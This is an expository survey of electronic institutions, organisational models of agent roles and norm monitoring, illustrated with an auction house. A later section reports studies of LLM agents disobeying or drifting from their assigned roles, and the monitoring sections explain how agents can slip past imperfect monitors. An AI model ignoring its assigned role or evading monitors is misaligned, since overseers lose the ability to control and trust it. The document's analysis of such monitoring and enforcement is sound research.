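An electronic institution is a program that defines the roles software agents can play, the dialogues they can hold and the consequences of what they say. Every message between the agents passes through the institution, which records who owes what. This allows a seller to trade with a stranger whose promises it cannot verify. Auction houses have long provided the same service for people.

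### From a fish market to a general method

The idea comes from Blanes, a fishing town in Catalonia where the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute of the Spanish National Research Council (IIIA-CSIC) once had its offices. In the town's market, an auctioneer calls falling prices for boxes of fish until a buyer accepts the price. In the doctoral thesis *Agent Mediated Auctions*, Noriega (1997) modelled this market as Fishmarket, a system of software agents.

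In the preface to the book edition, Noriega (1999) says the project began as a "toy problem domain". The rules around the bidding turned out to matter as much as the bidding. They determine who may trade, how sellers present their goods, how everyone must behave and how traders meet their public commitments. Noriega proposed similar rules for software agents, with a "governor" for each agent to enforce them, and extended the model to other kinds of auction and to less structured negotiation.

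Colleagues at the institute turned this into a general method, the subject of Juan Rodríguez-Aguilar's thesis, *On the design and construction of agent-mediated institutions* (2001). By 2004 the group had ISLANDER, an editor for specifying institutions, and AMELI, a platform for running them. AMELI reads the rules from a file, so a new institution needs a new specification and new staff agents, but not a new platform.

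### What a specification contains

*Engineering Open Environments with Electronic Institutions* (Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, 2004) divides the specification of an electronic institution into three parts: a shared language, a network of dialogues, and rules that create obligations. The method assumes that agents affect one another only by sending messages, so a message must represent any physical act, such as handing over an auction lot.

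The shared language, or dialogical framework, is a tuple ⟨O, L, I, Rᴵ, Rᴱ, Rˢ⟩. O is the vocabulary of the domain, L the language for the content of messages, and I a list of message types such as "inform" and "commit". Rᴵ and Rᴱ are the internal and external roles, and Rˢ contains relationships between roles, for instance that no agent may be auctioneer and buyer at once. In the auction, staff agents would play the internal roles of registrar, auctioneer, accountant and storekeeper. Outside agents can never take these roles, and here they can only be buyers. A message then looks like this:

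commit(buyer3, all, bid(lot 7, 50), 10:42)

The dialogues are called scenes. The designer draws each scene as a graph whose nodes are the states of the conversation. Each arc carries a message pattern or a time limit that moves the conversation to another state. A simple scene for selling one lot could have these arcs:

| From | To | Message or event | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | bidding | auctioneer informs all: offer(?lot, ?price) | none |
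| bidding | bidding | ?bidder commits to all: bid(!lot, ?price) | ?price ≥ !price + 5 |
| bidding | closing | 30 seconds without a valid bid | none |
| closing | sold | auctioneer informs all: sold(!lot, !bidder, !price) | someone has bid |
| closing | unsold | auctioneer informs all: withdrawn(!lot) | nobody has bid |

The punctuation follows *Communicating Open Systems*, by d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, which gives the fullest formal account of electronic institutions. A question mark introduces a value that the message supplies, and an exclamation mark refers to the value supplied last. The condition in the second row therefore requires each bid to exceed the previous price by at least five euros. The designer also sets how many agents can play each role and in which states they can enter or leave. In this example, buyers could enter at "start" and leave at "sold" or "unsold".

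The performative structure connects the scenes and determines who can move between them:

```
entry → registration → auction → payment → collection → exit
                          |
                          └→ exit   (only if the buyer has bought nothing)
```

Agents move from one scene to the next through transitions, where they may have to choose a scene or wait for other agents. In the fish market that d'Inverno and colleagues specify, the auctioneer, the accountant and two administrators can leave only together, once the supervisor has decided to close.

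Finally, normative rules create obligations that carry over from one scene to another. The duty to pay for a lot by noon the next day could read:

```
uttered(auction, closing, inform(auctioneer, all, sold(lot, b, price), t))
    → uttered(payment, inform(b, accountant, paid(lot, price), t′))
      ∧ t′ ≤ noon on the day after t
```

If the auctioneer announces in the auction scene that b has bought the lot, b must send the accountant a payment message in the payment scene before the deadline.

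The auction's other three rules need no such formula. A buyer that has paid can leave only through the collection scene, and a buyer that has not paid cannot enter it. The surcharge is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a kind that has caused logicians much trouble, but here the designer can represent it as a state in the payment scene's graph. A time limit moves the conversation from "due" to "overdue" at noon, and in the "overdue" state the buyer has to pay the surcharge as well.

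The designer cannot regiment the buyer's duty to pay, but the fish market of d'Inverno and colleagues avoids the need for that duty by deducting the price from the buyer's credit as soon as the auctioneer declares the sale.

### How AMELI runs the auction

Esteva, Rosell and colleagues explain in *AMELI* that the platform is itself a group of agents. An institution manager admits outside agents and starts scenes. Each running scene has a scene manager, and each transition has a transition manager. Each outside agent gets a governor, the only part of the platform it can contact. Designers can program an outside agent in any way, as long as it can open a communication channel to its governor.

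Suppose the last price for lot 7 is 45 euros and the buyer wants to bid 50. The fourth and fifth steps below follow the more detailed account by d'Inverno and colleagues.

1. The buyer asks its governor to say "bid(lot 7, 50)" in the auction scene.
2. The governor checks the request and replies "agree". It would reply "refuse" to an incorrect request and "unknown" to one it could not understand.
3. The governor forwards the bid to the scene manager.
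4. The scene manager collects the patterns on the arcs that leave the current state and fills in the known values, lot 7 and 45 euros. Exactly one pattern must match the bid.
5. The scene manager checks the condition on that arc. Since 50 ≥ 45 + 5, the bid is valid.
6. The scene manager records the new price and bidder, restarts the 30-second limit and sends the bid to the other participants' governors, which pass it on.
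7. The buyer's governor reports "success".

If the buyer bids 47 instead, the bid matches the same pattern but fails the condition. The conversation stays where it was, and the governor reports the failure and its reason. The other traders don't receive the bid. Esteva and colleagues show a log of a similar case from a market where both buyers and sellers submit offers. A buyer called BIGWire tried to order 0 units at 18 euros, and the scene manager rejected the order because it violated a constraint.

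The bid of 47 is void but not an offence, so AMELI, like the database and web-server software discussed earlier, does not separate permission from power. A designer who wants to penalise a message has to give it its own arc. In d'Inverno and colleagues' fish market, a bid that exceeds the buyer's credit has such an arc, which discards the bid and returns to the same state. A designer could add a fine to that arc in one line.

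When the auctioneer announces the sale, a rule engine in the buyer's governor adds the payment to the buyer's list of pending obligations, and the governor informs the buyer. It also creates a temporary rule, with the buyer and price filled in, that deletes the obligation once the buyer pays. AMELI's basic operations only add and remove obligations, so the designer has to build any penalty for not paying into the scenes.

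D'Inverno and colleagues define the exact state of a running institution in Z, a specification language based on set theory. The state covers all running scenes and transitions, the agents active in them, the roles each agent may play, and variables for the institution as a whole, such as an average market price. For each scene, it includes the current point in the conversation, the agents present, those waiting to leave, the time since the last change and a history of recorded values. After the valid bid, the history for lot 7 might be:

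| Move | Values recorded |
|---|---|
| start → bidding | lot = 7, price = 40 |
| bidding → bidding | bidder = buyer1, price = 45 |
| bidding → bidding | bidder = buyer3, price = 50 |

Fifteen operations can change an electronic institution's state. Agents can trigger six of them: requesting access, joining, speaking, choosing a destination, dropping a destination, and leaving. The platform performs the other nine. The state doesn't record what a buyer believes or wants, so the software can judge the next bid without the guesswork that FIPA's definitions required. It also doesn't include shared goals, which organisational models of roles and groups add.

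### What the designer can check beforehand

ISLANDER checks a specification for four kinds of error before anyone runs it:

- **References:** every role, scene or term that the specification mentions must exist.
- **Movement between scenes:** agents must be able to reach every scene meant for their role, and to reach the exit from there.
- **Dialogue within a scene:** every state must be reachable from the start, and a final state must be reachable from every state.
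- **Obligations:** agents must be able to reach the scenes where they have to fulfil them.

For example, if the designer deleted the payment scene but kept the duty to pay, the buyer would have nowhere to fulfil that duty, and ISLANDER would report an error.

These checks cover only the structure of the institution. To find out whether prices collapse when few buyers turn up, the designer has to run a simulation with the group's tool SIMDEI, which can fill the institution with different populations of agents. Another tool generates the outline of an agent from the specification, but someone still has to program how the agent makes decisions, and the simulation is informative only to the extent that those decisions are realistic.

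Simulation can also catch mistakes that a structural check would miss. The worked example by d'Inverno and colleagues appears to contain one. In their table of messages, the auctioneer can declare a sale only if the price is at or below the reserve price, a condition that belongs to the withdrawal of an unsold lot. But the auctioneer only calls prices above the reserve, so the scene would get stuck after the first successful bid. A structural check would not detect this, because the graph still has an arc from that state to the end, but simulating one sale would expose the problem.

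D'Inverno and colleagues acknowledge that ISLANDER checks only some of the properties they define, and that a programmer has to build each new check into the tool. They had no automatic way to prove that an institution built with ISLANDER was correct.

### Applications

The best-documented application was again for fish auctions. Buyers at these Mediterranean auctions had to be in the hall, so a company that wanted to buy in several towns needed a representative in each. *MASFIT* (Cuni, Esteva and colleagues, 2004) connected the halls' existing computer systems to an electronic institution, through which software agents could bid in several auctions at once against the human buyers in the halls.

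The price in these auctions drops four times a second, so a bid sent over a slow connection could arrive too late. A buyer agent therefore sends its price limit to a staff agent that runs on the auction house's computers, and the staff agent bids when the price has fallen far enough. Cuni and colleagues describe an example run with two auction houses, Tarragona and Vilanova, and four buyer agents, three of which set limits of 10, 12 and 12.50 euros for the same lot. People could also train their agents on records of past auctions before letting them spend money.

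D'Inverno and colleagues list many other uses, including voting, supply networks, public procurement, online games and dispute resolution. They say they had built some of these systems, but don't report how many users, transactions or installations there were.

Electronic institutions show little sign of wide adoption in industry. The foreword to Noriega's book mentions that several companies had approached the institute. More than 15 years after development of the tools began, de Jonge, Rodriguez-Aguilar and colleagues, in *Infrastructures to engineer open environments as electronic institutions*, illustrated their newest platform with an imagined social network rather than a real customer's application.

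### Limits and replies

The designer has to foresee every type of message. If a buyer offers "50, if I can collect on Friday", the governor will report an error even if the auction house would accept, because no arc allows conditional bids. Protocols based on commitments are more flexible. D'Inverno and colleagues concede that such protocols might offer an elegant way to change a dialogue or add a scene during a run, which their own framework was not designed to do. But they say the framework could be extended to handle commitments by storing them in the institution's state and adding operations to create and discharge them.

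De Jonge and colleagues respond to the same limit by letting communities write their own rules. Their version of AMELI runs on the members' computers instead of a central server, and members can publish specifications and search for institutions to join. This makes it easier to start a new institution, but they describe no way to change the rules of a running one. Agents take part by sending ordinary web requests, so a language-model agent could join as easily as any other program, though its messages would still have to fit the patterns.

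Another limit is that the platform can check only what passes through it. If two buyers agree by telephone not to bid against each other, all their messages in the auction are still valid. Noriega (2006) describes an institution as "a nicely fenced plot in an open field". Arcos and colleagues accept this limit and say that an institution in principle disregards whatever happens outside it. They claim to handle only a restricted kind of openness, in which participants are independent but willing to follow a common set of conventions.

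D'Inverno and colleagues likewise exclude systems whose members are unable or unwilling to comply with any regulation. The platform is still meant to cope with fraudulent agents, and a buyer that trades only through its governor can attempt any number of forbidden bids without doing harm. However, the platform cannot verify reports of payment. D'Inverno and colleagues leave the links to real money, identities and legal liability to whoever builds the particular institution.

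Some researchers object that agents should be able to break norms. D'Inverno and colleagues report three of their reasons: legal systems work this way, a violation sometimes serves the common goal, and autonomy is pointless if an agent cannot disobey. D'Inverno and colleagues reply that their model does not prescribe a particular method of enforcement, and that designers can add norms that agents can violate, along with staff agents to police them.

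Without such additions, a buyer whose lot turns out to be a forgery must still pay before it can leave the institution specified above. A creditor can release a debtor from a social commitment, but in this institution it can release the buyer from the debt only if the designer has included an arc for a message that cancels the sale.

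## Organisational models of roles, groups and missions

Suppose the auction house's accountant agent crashes just after a sale. Every message so far has been valid, so the electronic institution detects no violation. Its protocol defines which messages an accountant may send, but not which agent should take over if the accountant fails to act.

An organisational model supplies this information by describing a group of agents in terms of roles, shared goals and duties. *Modeling Agent Institutions*, by Fornara, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues, distinguishes institutions, which focus on what can be done, from organisations, which focus on who does it. An organisational model can also let the agents choose their method. The house can require the accountant to have the payment on record by three o'clock without prescribing each message, so accountants built by two developers may do the job quite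 differently.

Artikis and Pitt's *Specifying Open Agent Systems* reviews an earlier line of work on modelling companies, which assigned goals to each role and defined who had authority over whom. The earlier work had no mechanism for dealing with members that failed to do their part.

### The three parts of MOISE+

Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2002) introduced MOISE+ in *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations*, using the example of a football team. A team needs rehearsed plays so that its players don't have to work out a joint plan from scratch each time and lose the good ones. It also needs positions to guide the players when no play fits the situation. MOISE+ therefore describes structure and plans separately and connects them through duties.

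The structural part defines roles and groups. A role is a set of constraints that an agent accepts when it joins a group, and a group is "well formed" when each role has neither too few nor too many holders. An agent may hold two roles at once only if the designer has declared them compatible. Links between roles determine whether the holders of one role have authority over the holders of another, may communicate with them, or may only know about them. Authority implies permission to communicate, which in turn implies permission to know about the other role's holders.

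The functional part breaks a shared goal into a tree of smaller ones. Agents may have to achieve these in sequence or in parallel, or choose one of them. The designer then bundles goals into missions, and an agent that commits to a mission takes on all of its goals.

The deontic part states which roles may or must commit to which missions. *Moise specifications* (Hübner, 2013) gives each norm a condition, a role, a type (obligation or permission), a mission and a deadline. Prohibition needs no separate type because the platform by default rejects any commitment that no norm permits or requires.

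A role can oblige the agent that holds it to commit to a mission. Once committed, the agent must achieve each goal in the mission when that goal becomes "enabled", that is, when the goals before it are complete.

### Staffing the auction house

A small specification for the auction house's staff could look like this, in simplified notation:

```
group saleroom
  roles       manager 1, auctioneer 1, accountant 1, storekeeper 1
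  authority   manager over all other roles
  compatible  auctioneer and storekeeper

scheme settle_lot
  lot settled = lot sold, then lot ready, then lot handed over
  lot ready   = payment recorded and lot packed, in parallel

missions
  mSell   {lot sold}                      1 agent
  mBook   {payment recorded}              1 or 2 agents
  mStore  {lot packed, lot handed over}   1 agent
```

One agent may be both auctioneer and storekeeper. No agent may be both accountant and storekeeper, so nobody can confirm a payment and also release the lot. A separate monitoring scheme contains one more mission, mRepair, for dealing with failures. These norms connect the roles to the missions:

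| Norm | Condition | Role | Type | Mission | Time to commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | none | auctioneer | obligation | mSell | 1 hour |
| n2 | none | accountant | obligation | mBook | 1 hour |
| n3 | none | storekeeper | obligation | mStore | 1 hour |
| n4 | none | manager | permission | mBook | no limit |
| n5 | an agent misses a goal's deadline | manager | obligation | mRepair | 3 hours |

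Norm n5 follows an example of Hübner's in which several agents write a paper together, and the editor must take on a sanctioning mission if a writer misses a goal.

No goal becomes enabled until every mission has enough agents, so the auctioneer cannot start before an accountant has committed to mBook. Suppose that all the staff have committed, that "payment recorded" has a deadline of one day, and that the accountant then crashes:

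1. At three in the afternoon, the auctioneer sells lot 7 and reports this to the platform. "Payment recorded" and "lot packed" become enabled, and the accountant has until three the next day to achieve the first.
2. The buyer pays at eleven the next morning, but the accountant records nothing.
3. The storekeeper packs the lot and then has to wait, because "lot handed over" is not enabled until the payment is on record.
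4. At three, the deadline passes. The platform detects the missed goal, and n5 gives the manager three hours to commit to mRepair.
5. The manager also commits to mBook, as n4 permits, and records the payment. "Lot handed over" becomes enabled, and the buyer gets the lot.

The last step works only if the designer lets more than one agent commit to mBook and specifies that one agent is enough to achieve "payment recorded". If mBook had room for just one agent, the platform would reject the manager's commitment, since the crashed accountant still occupies the place. Without the second condition, the platform would keep waiting for the accountant, because by default every agent committed to a goal must achieve it (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2010, *Moise tutorial*).

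The platform can detect that a goal has not been achieved, but not why. If the buyer had never paid, the accountant would have had nothing to record, and n5 would still have applied. The manager therefore needs to find the cause before punishing anyone. The platform can also miss a violation, because agents report which goals they have achieved. If an accountant falsely reports a payment, the platform treats the accountant's obligation as fulfilled, and the storekeeper then hands over an unpaid lot.

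MOISE+ regiments many of its organisational rules by default. The platform prevents agents from taking a role that is already full, reporting goals that are not yet enabled, or leaving an unfinished mission. It also stops an agent from resigning if its group would then be too small for the scheme the group is running. The designer can replace many of these blocks with a norm that obliges someone to deal with the problem, as n5 does for missed goals.

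But the manager may fail too. In Hübner's example, no norm obliges anyone to act if the editor neglects the sanctioning mission, and the program only signals a failure. The auction house could appoint a second supervisor, but however many it adds, the last one will have no supervisor.

### Contracts, powers and negotiated norms

In MOISE+, every accountant in the group has the same duties. The model in *An Organization-oriented Model for Agent Societies* (Dignum, Meyer and colleagues, 2002) was designed to leave more room for individual terms. It has three layers, and Virginia Dignum later developed it into OperA. The organisational model defines roles, norms and patterns of interaction. The social model assigns agents to roles through "social contracts", which resemble employment contracts and set the period, conditions and sanctions. The interaction model contains contracts between the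 agents themselves.

OperA uses landmarks, which are conditions that an interaction must satisfy, instead of a fixed protocol. In one example, the landmarks for a trade oblige the buyer to pay but do not specify the procedure. The buyer and seller of a bicycle then agree that the seller has two days to deliver, after which the buyer has one day to pay. Adding more landmarks leaves the agents less to decide for themselves.

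Contracts also help when an agent has to be replaced. Dignum and her co-authors suggest a rule that a new role-holder must take over the contracts its predecessor accepted. A new accountant could not then disown the invoices left by the one that crashed. They had no method yet for matching an agent's abilities to a role, so the house might still give the accountant role to an agent that can't perform it.

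OCeAN and ANTE model institutions, so they deal more with rules than with shared plans. OCeAN lets a designer write a reusable institution, such as an English auction, that gives each role its powers and norms. Like the NetBill rules, it distinguishes power from permission. An extension called MANET places institutions in "institutional spaces", which register events and enforce the norms.

According to Fornara and colleagues, an early OCeAN prototype based on the event calculus ran an English auction but scaled badly as they added agents and concepts. They began moving the model to OWL, a standard web language for describing concepts. But OWL reasoners do not treat a fact as false just because it is absent, so the software has to add the assumption that an unrecorded payment did not happen. Without it, the software could never conclude that a buyer had missed a deadline.

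ANTE is designed for contracts that agents negotiate while the system is running. Each contract creates a new context, which inherits default rules from the broader context around it unless the parties override them. Trusted third parties report what happens outside the software. For example, the auction house could give a bank the power to report payments instead of relying on the accountant's word. ANTE can also adjust its fines to the agents' behaviour, although higher fines make contracts riskier and may discourage agents from signing them.

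The models differ in where they keep norms and who checks them:

| Model | Where the norms are | Who checks them |
|---|---|---|
| MOISE+ | in the organisation's specification, outside the agents | the organisation platform, from the agents' reports |
| OperA | in the organisational model, with individual terms in contracts | monitoring agents named in the contracts |
| OCeAN with MANET | in the institution's specification, attached to roles | the institutional space where the agents act |
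| ANTE | in nested contexts, one for each contract | the normative environment, from third parties' reports |

### One running program

A specification of roles and missions has an effect only if agents can perceive their duties and act on them. JaCaMo makes this possible by combining Jason for BDI agents, CArtAgO for the environment and Moise, the software version of MOISE+, for the organisation. *Dimensions in programming multi-agent systems*, by Boissier, Bordini and colleagues, explains how the three platforms fit together.

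The environment consists of "artefacts", shared tools with operations that agents can call and properties that they can observe. The auction house's ledger could be an artefact with an operation for entering a payment. When an agent focuses on the ledger, it gets beliefs about the ledger's observable contents, and these beliefs stay up to date. The organisation platform is also a set of artefacts, so an agent can perceive its obligations in the same way.

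When "payment recorded" becomes enabled, the accountant perceives a new obligation. A ready-made plan from JaCaMo's library can turn the obligation into a goal, and the accountant then looks for one of its own plans to achieve it. That plan calls the ledger's operation and reports success, and the platform enables the next goal. The library plan is optional, so a programmer can instead write an accountant that decides whether to comply.

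This division lets a designer reorder the goals without changing the agents' code or stopping the system. However, the names of the agents' plans must match the names of the goals. An accountant whose plan is called "enter_payment" will not respond to a goal called "payment_recorded" unless someone supplies a translation.

When an agent misses its goal, Boissier and colleagues have the platform signal the violation to the other agents in the scheme. One of them might blacklist the offender and mark the goal as satisfied so that work can continue. In the auction, marking "payment recorded" as satisfied would release the lot without any record that the buyer had paid, so the manager should do the missing work instead.

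### What a role prompt leaves out

Teams of language-model agents usually get their roles from prompts. *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (2026) includes a prompt for a chief product officer that names the role, the company and the responsibilities. A similar prompt might give a model a role (the auction house's accountant), a goal with a deadline (it must record each payment within a day of the sale) and a line of authority (it reports to the manager).

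The software around the prompts adds some structure. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) defines an AI organisation as a set of models, the connections between them and a role prompt for each. The connections serve the same function as MOISE+'s communication links. *Aime* (2025) describes how MetaGPT and ChatDev, which simulate software companies, also make their agents follow structured procedures. These procedures resemble the ordered goals of a scheme. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) adds an explicit assignment of responsibilities and a single-owner rule that the software checks when it loads the team.

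A role prompt alone does not limit how many agents hold a role, keep incompatible roles apart or track which goals are due. A designer could write these rules into the prompt, but they would still be instructions to one agent. If the accountant crashes, its duty is recorded only in its own prompt. In MOISE+, the platform records the obligation and can still alert the manager.

A running agent may also ignore its prompt. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) points out that an agent told not to consult certain sources might still retrieve them if someone prompts it differently, whereas a restriction in the architecture does not depend on the agent's compliance. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) cites several studies in which agents disobeyed their assigned roles or drifted from them.

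*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classifies 36 of the issues it examined (3.8%) as role problems. Of these, 30 concern software that failed to assign a role properly and 6 concern wrong labels in logs. The low percentage is weak evidence that agents rarely disobey their roles, because an agent that quietly stops following its role may never cause an error that a developer would report.

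Making one agent responsible can still help a great deal. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), designating a safety lead raised a team's safety score by about 26 percentage points, compared with 15 for a safety document and 32 for both. Most of the lead's effect disappeared after controlling for whether the agents tested for problems, found them and fixed them. This suggests a lead helps mainly by getting someone to do this work, which is also the purpose of assigning a mission to a role.

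*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) argues against assigning any fixed roles. People need time to retrain, but a language model can switch from architect to analyst without retraining, so fixed roles impose a human limitation on it. The paper's results still support some structure, since near-total autonomy gave the worst quality score (0.503) and a sequential procedure gave the best in the pilot (0.724).

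The argument is reasonable when a role represents expertise, as in many role prompts, but a MOISE+ role represents duties and restrictions. The auction house separates the accountant from the storekeeper because no agent should both confirm a payment and release the lot. That rule is more necessary when an agent can switch effortlessly between the two jobs.

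## Detecting violations and responding to them

Separating the roles of accountant and storekeeper makes it harder to steal goods up for auction, but the accountant can still record a payment that never arrived. The auction house must also choose whether to prevent such violations (regimentation) or respond to them afterwards (enforcement). Regimentation may block acts that would have done no harm, while enforcement comes only after any harm is done and cannot address violations that nobody detects.

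### The limits of prevention

*Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) models prevention as a "guard", a function that takes the system's history and returns the next states it allows. An ideal guard prevents every violation, blocks nothing that complies with the norm, and always allows at least one next state.

For some norms, no guard can do all of this. For example, a norm may require a buyer to pay eventually but set no deadline. A guard that forces payment today rules out paying tomorrow, which the norm allows, while one that always allows another day lets the buyer wait forever. A deadline solves this in theory, because on the last day the guard can allow only states in which the buyer has paid, but the house cannot make an autonomous buyer pay.

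A guard may also have to step in long before the violation. If a buyer without funds wins an auction lot, it will miss the payment deadline whatever happens next, so the guard has to block the bid. Alechina and colleagues show that for some norms a guard must look ahead as far as the longest path through the system that never repeats a state.

Prevention is most valuable where the house could not undo the harm. For example, if a buyer's agent reveals its client's price limit, a fine cannot make the limit secret again.

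### What a monitor can distinguish

Enforcement depends on a monitor. Let a run be one course of events in the system. A monitor is then a function m that maps each run r to an observation m(r), and it cannot distinguish two runs that have the same observation. Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout analysed monitors in these terms in 2013, when most work on norms still assumed that monitors detect every violation. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, use the same idea to define three verdicts on a run:

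- "true" (a violation) if every run with the same observation violates the norm,
- "false" (no violation) if none of them does, and
- "undefined" if some do and some do not.

A monitor is perfect for a norm if it never returns "undefined".

Suppose the auction house forbids sellers to bid on their own lots, even through another agent, because such bids push up the price. Its monitor records every message and the registered owner of every agent. Here are two possible runs:

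| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer1 bids 45 | on its own account | on the seller's secret instructions |
| Buyer3 bids 50 | and wins | and wins |
| What the monitor records | bids of 45 and 50, no shared owner | bids of 45 and 50, no shared owner |
| Violation? | no | yes |

The monitor returns "undefined" for both cases. Better log-analysis software would not help, because the logs are identical. But the same monitor is perfect for the rule that each bid must exceed the last by five euros.

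Bulling and his co-authors studied how to combine monitors. If the seller rewards buyer1 by bank transfer, the bank has a record of the transfer and the house has a record of the bids. Neither has both, but together they can tell run B from run A. If the seller pays in cash, they can't, because the bank has no record of the payment.

In a large system, a central monitor can require a lot of resources. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) proposes that the agents monitor one another, with an artificial currency giving them enough incentive to do so. In simulations, the theoretical results held with as few as 1,000 agents.

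### Replacing a norm that nobody can monitor

When better observation is too expensive or impossible, a designer can change the norm instead. In Alechina, Dastani and Logan's example, the speed limit on a ring road is 60 mph and cars travel at 60, 70 or 80. A camera can distinguish 80 from the other speeds, but not 60 from 70. Their method raises the limit to 70, which the camera can monitor perfectly.

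Every run that violates the replacement norm must also violate the original one, so the system never punishes an innocent agent, although some violations go undetected. The best replacement is the one that meets this condition and misses the fewest violations.

To find it, they work on three fields of the norm's record: the activation condition c, the content φ and the deadline d. Each has two observable versions. The inner version, φ⁻, holds only where the observation guarantees φ. The outer version, φ⁺, holds wherever the observation leaves φ possible. The best replacements for an obligation (O) and a prohibition (F) are:

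- (c, O(φ), d) becomes (c⁻, O(φ⁺), d⁻)
- (c, F(φ), d) becomes (c⁻, F(φ⁻), d⁺)

This resolves any doubt in the agent's favor. An obligation counts as fulfilled if the agent may have fulfilled it, and a prohibition counts as broken only if the agent certainly broke it.

The auction's ban applies from the opening of a lot to its close, and the house can observe both, so only the ban's content has to change, from "an agent acting for the seller bids" to "an agent registered to the seller bids". The monitor can detect every violation of the new rule, but run B is no longer a violation. The outer version would instead ban every bid that might come from the seller. Since any buyer might be acting for the seller, this would ban all bids and end the auction.

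The replacement also matters to the agents, who need to know which norm is really in force before they can decide whether to comply. A driver who knows about the camera can drive at 70, and a seller who knows about the register can borrow a friend's agent. Alechina, Dastani and Logan also mention a university that requires lecturers to return proper feedback on time. Software can check that a message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text, but a lecturer can satisfy that check with padding. A language model could assess the feedback itself, but its mistakes might lead to unfair punishment.

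### When a fine deters

*A Framework for Monitoring Agent-Based Normative Systems* describes enforcement as a way to make non-compliance a net loss for the agent. If an agent gains g from a violation, and the house detects it with probability p and imposes a sanction s, the sanction deters the agent only if

p × s > g

Suppose a seller's secret bid raises the price by 30 euros and the auction house catches one such seller in five. A fine of 100 euros costs the seller 20 euros on average, so cheating is still profitable. To make it unprofitable, the fine has to exceed 30 / 0.2 = 150 euros, or 600 euros if the house catches only one seller in twenty.

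The house can set a smaller fine if it also takes back the 30 euros from every seller it catches. If it catches one in five, sellers keep an average of 24 euros, and any fine above 120 euros is enough to deter them. But if the house monitors only the register of owners, it never catches a seller who uses a friend's agent, and no fine will deter that seller.

The formula assumes that the agent knows p and s, cares only about the average result, and measures fines and gains on the same scale. *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019) also assumes rational agents and comparable amounts, and gives each type of agent a maximum it will pay to break a norm. In one example, 60% of agents will pay up to 2, 30% up to 3, and 10% nothing. If the system fines every violation, a fine of 1 leaves 90% with a reason to violate the norm, a fine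 just above 2 leaves 30%, and a fine above 3 leaves none.

These percentages are upper bounds, because traffic may prevent an agent from speeding even when it has a reason to. A low violation rate is therefore weak evidence that a fine works. The calculation also does not apply to accidental violations, such as a buyer sending its payment to the wrong account, because the buyer gains nothing that a fine could outweigh.

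The formula also works only if the violator is still there to pay, but software agents are disposable. If the owner of a banned agent can register a copy for 5 euros, a lifetime ban costs the owner only 5 euros. The owner can escape a fine in the same way, by abandoning the account. At a detection rate of one in five, the expected loss is 1 euro, against a gain of 30. To deter the seller, the house would need to hold a deposit of more than 145 euros, so that losing it and registering again would together cost more than 150.

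An agent that restarts without memory of its fine cannot learn from it. Experiments are needed to find out whether a language-model agent responds to the threat of a fine. The owner is a better target if the house can identify the owner and collect the money. An owner who wants to avoid further fines can correct the program and replace every copy, so one fine may change the behaviour of a thousand agents.

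### Repair and accountability

A fine does not help buyer3, who paid too much because of the seller's secret bid. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) discusses four kinds of remedy, including sanctions. The house could also correct the error by holding the sale again, compensate buyer3 for the overcharge, or prevent a repetition by checking who controls each new bidder. These three remedies do not depend on the goals or memory of the seller's agent, and they also suit accidental violations. But the house still has to discover the violation, and if the seller has disappeared, someone else has to pay the compensation.

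Someone has to find out what happened before choosing a remedy. In the accountability process that Cranefield and Oren describe, an agent first gives an account of what it did. The person or agent entitled to that account then questions it, judges it and decides on any remedy.

This process needs logs in which the agent records, for each decision, the relevant facts, the options it considered, its reasons for choosing one, and the result. The agent must decide what to record before anyone knows what will go wrong, and a full record could expose the affairs of other clients. The agent must also have a duty to answer questions, including follow-ups, and there must be a forum with the authority to judge the answers and impose remedies. In an auction, the forum should compare the agent's account with the institution's message log, because the agent could have invented its reasons afterwards.

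Cranefield and Oren describe software that already does part of this, an extension of JaCaMo by Baldoni and colleagues. It records who owes an account to whom, under what condition and in what form. Each account is a sequence of events and is delivered only once. Cranefield and Oren argue that open systems also need debate, because the agents may differ in their knowledge, plans and norms.

A fictional earthquake response illustrates such a debate. A robot delivers supplies hours late, and the condition of the wounded gets much worse. The human operator asks why the robot did not take the direct route, and it answers that a rescue robot was blocking the way. On the detour, the supply robot met an obstacle that was not on its map. The operator asks why it had not requested a new map. A norm allowed such requests only for high-priority missions with a map at least a day old, and this map was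 two hours old. The robot had followed the norm, so a monitor would have found no violation. The operator lowers the minimum map age to one hour.

### Revising norms that miss their purpose

When agents comply and the result is still bad, a higher fine will not help. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz therefore compare how often a system meets its objectives when agents obey a norm and when they violate it. The norm is useful if

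P(objectives met | norm obeyed) > P(objectives met | norm violated)

Their program estimates these probabilities from monitoring data, accounting for circumstances such as heavy traffic. It then uses information about the agents' preferences to adjust the sanction. In a traffic simulator, it found the best sanctions faster than methods that lacked this information.

A designer of an open system rarely knows the agents' preferences. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, use logged runs to revise norms instead. A person or program labels each run good or bad according to the system's objectives. In their highway simulation, the labels depend on a vehicle's emissions and travel time, while the norms concern its speed and distance from other vehicles. The method then searches for revised norms that prohibit more of the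 bad runs and fewer of the good ones.

Their method revises prohibitions, but the same comparison is useful for the auction's payment deadline. Suppose the house pays its sellers at four in the afternoon and labels a sale bad if the buyer's money is not available by then. A hundred sales might look like this:

| | Buyer paid by noon | Buyer paid after noon |
|---|---|---|
| Good result | 78 | 15 |
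| Bad result | 2 | 5 |

The noon deadline classifies 83 sales correctly. If the 15 harmless late payments all arrived before four, a four o'clock deadline would raise this to 98. It would not help with the two buyers who paid by noon but whose bank later reversed the payment. Those cases need a different rule, such as counting a payment only once the bank has confirmed it.

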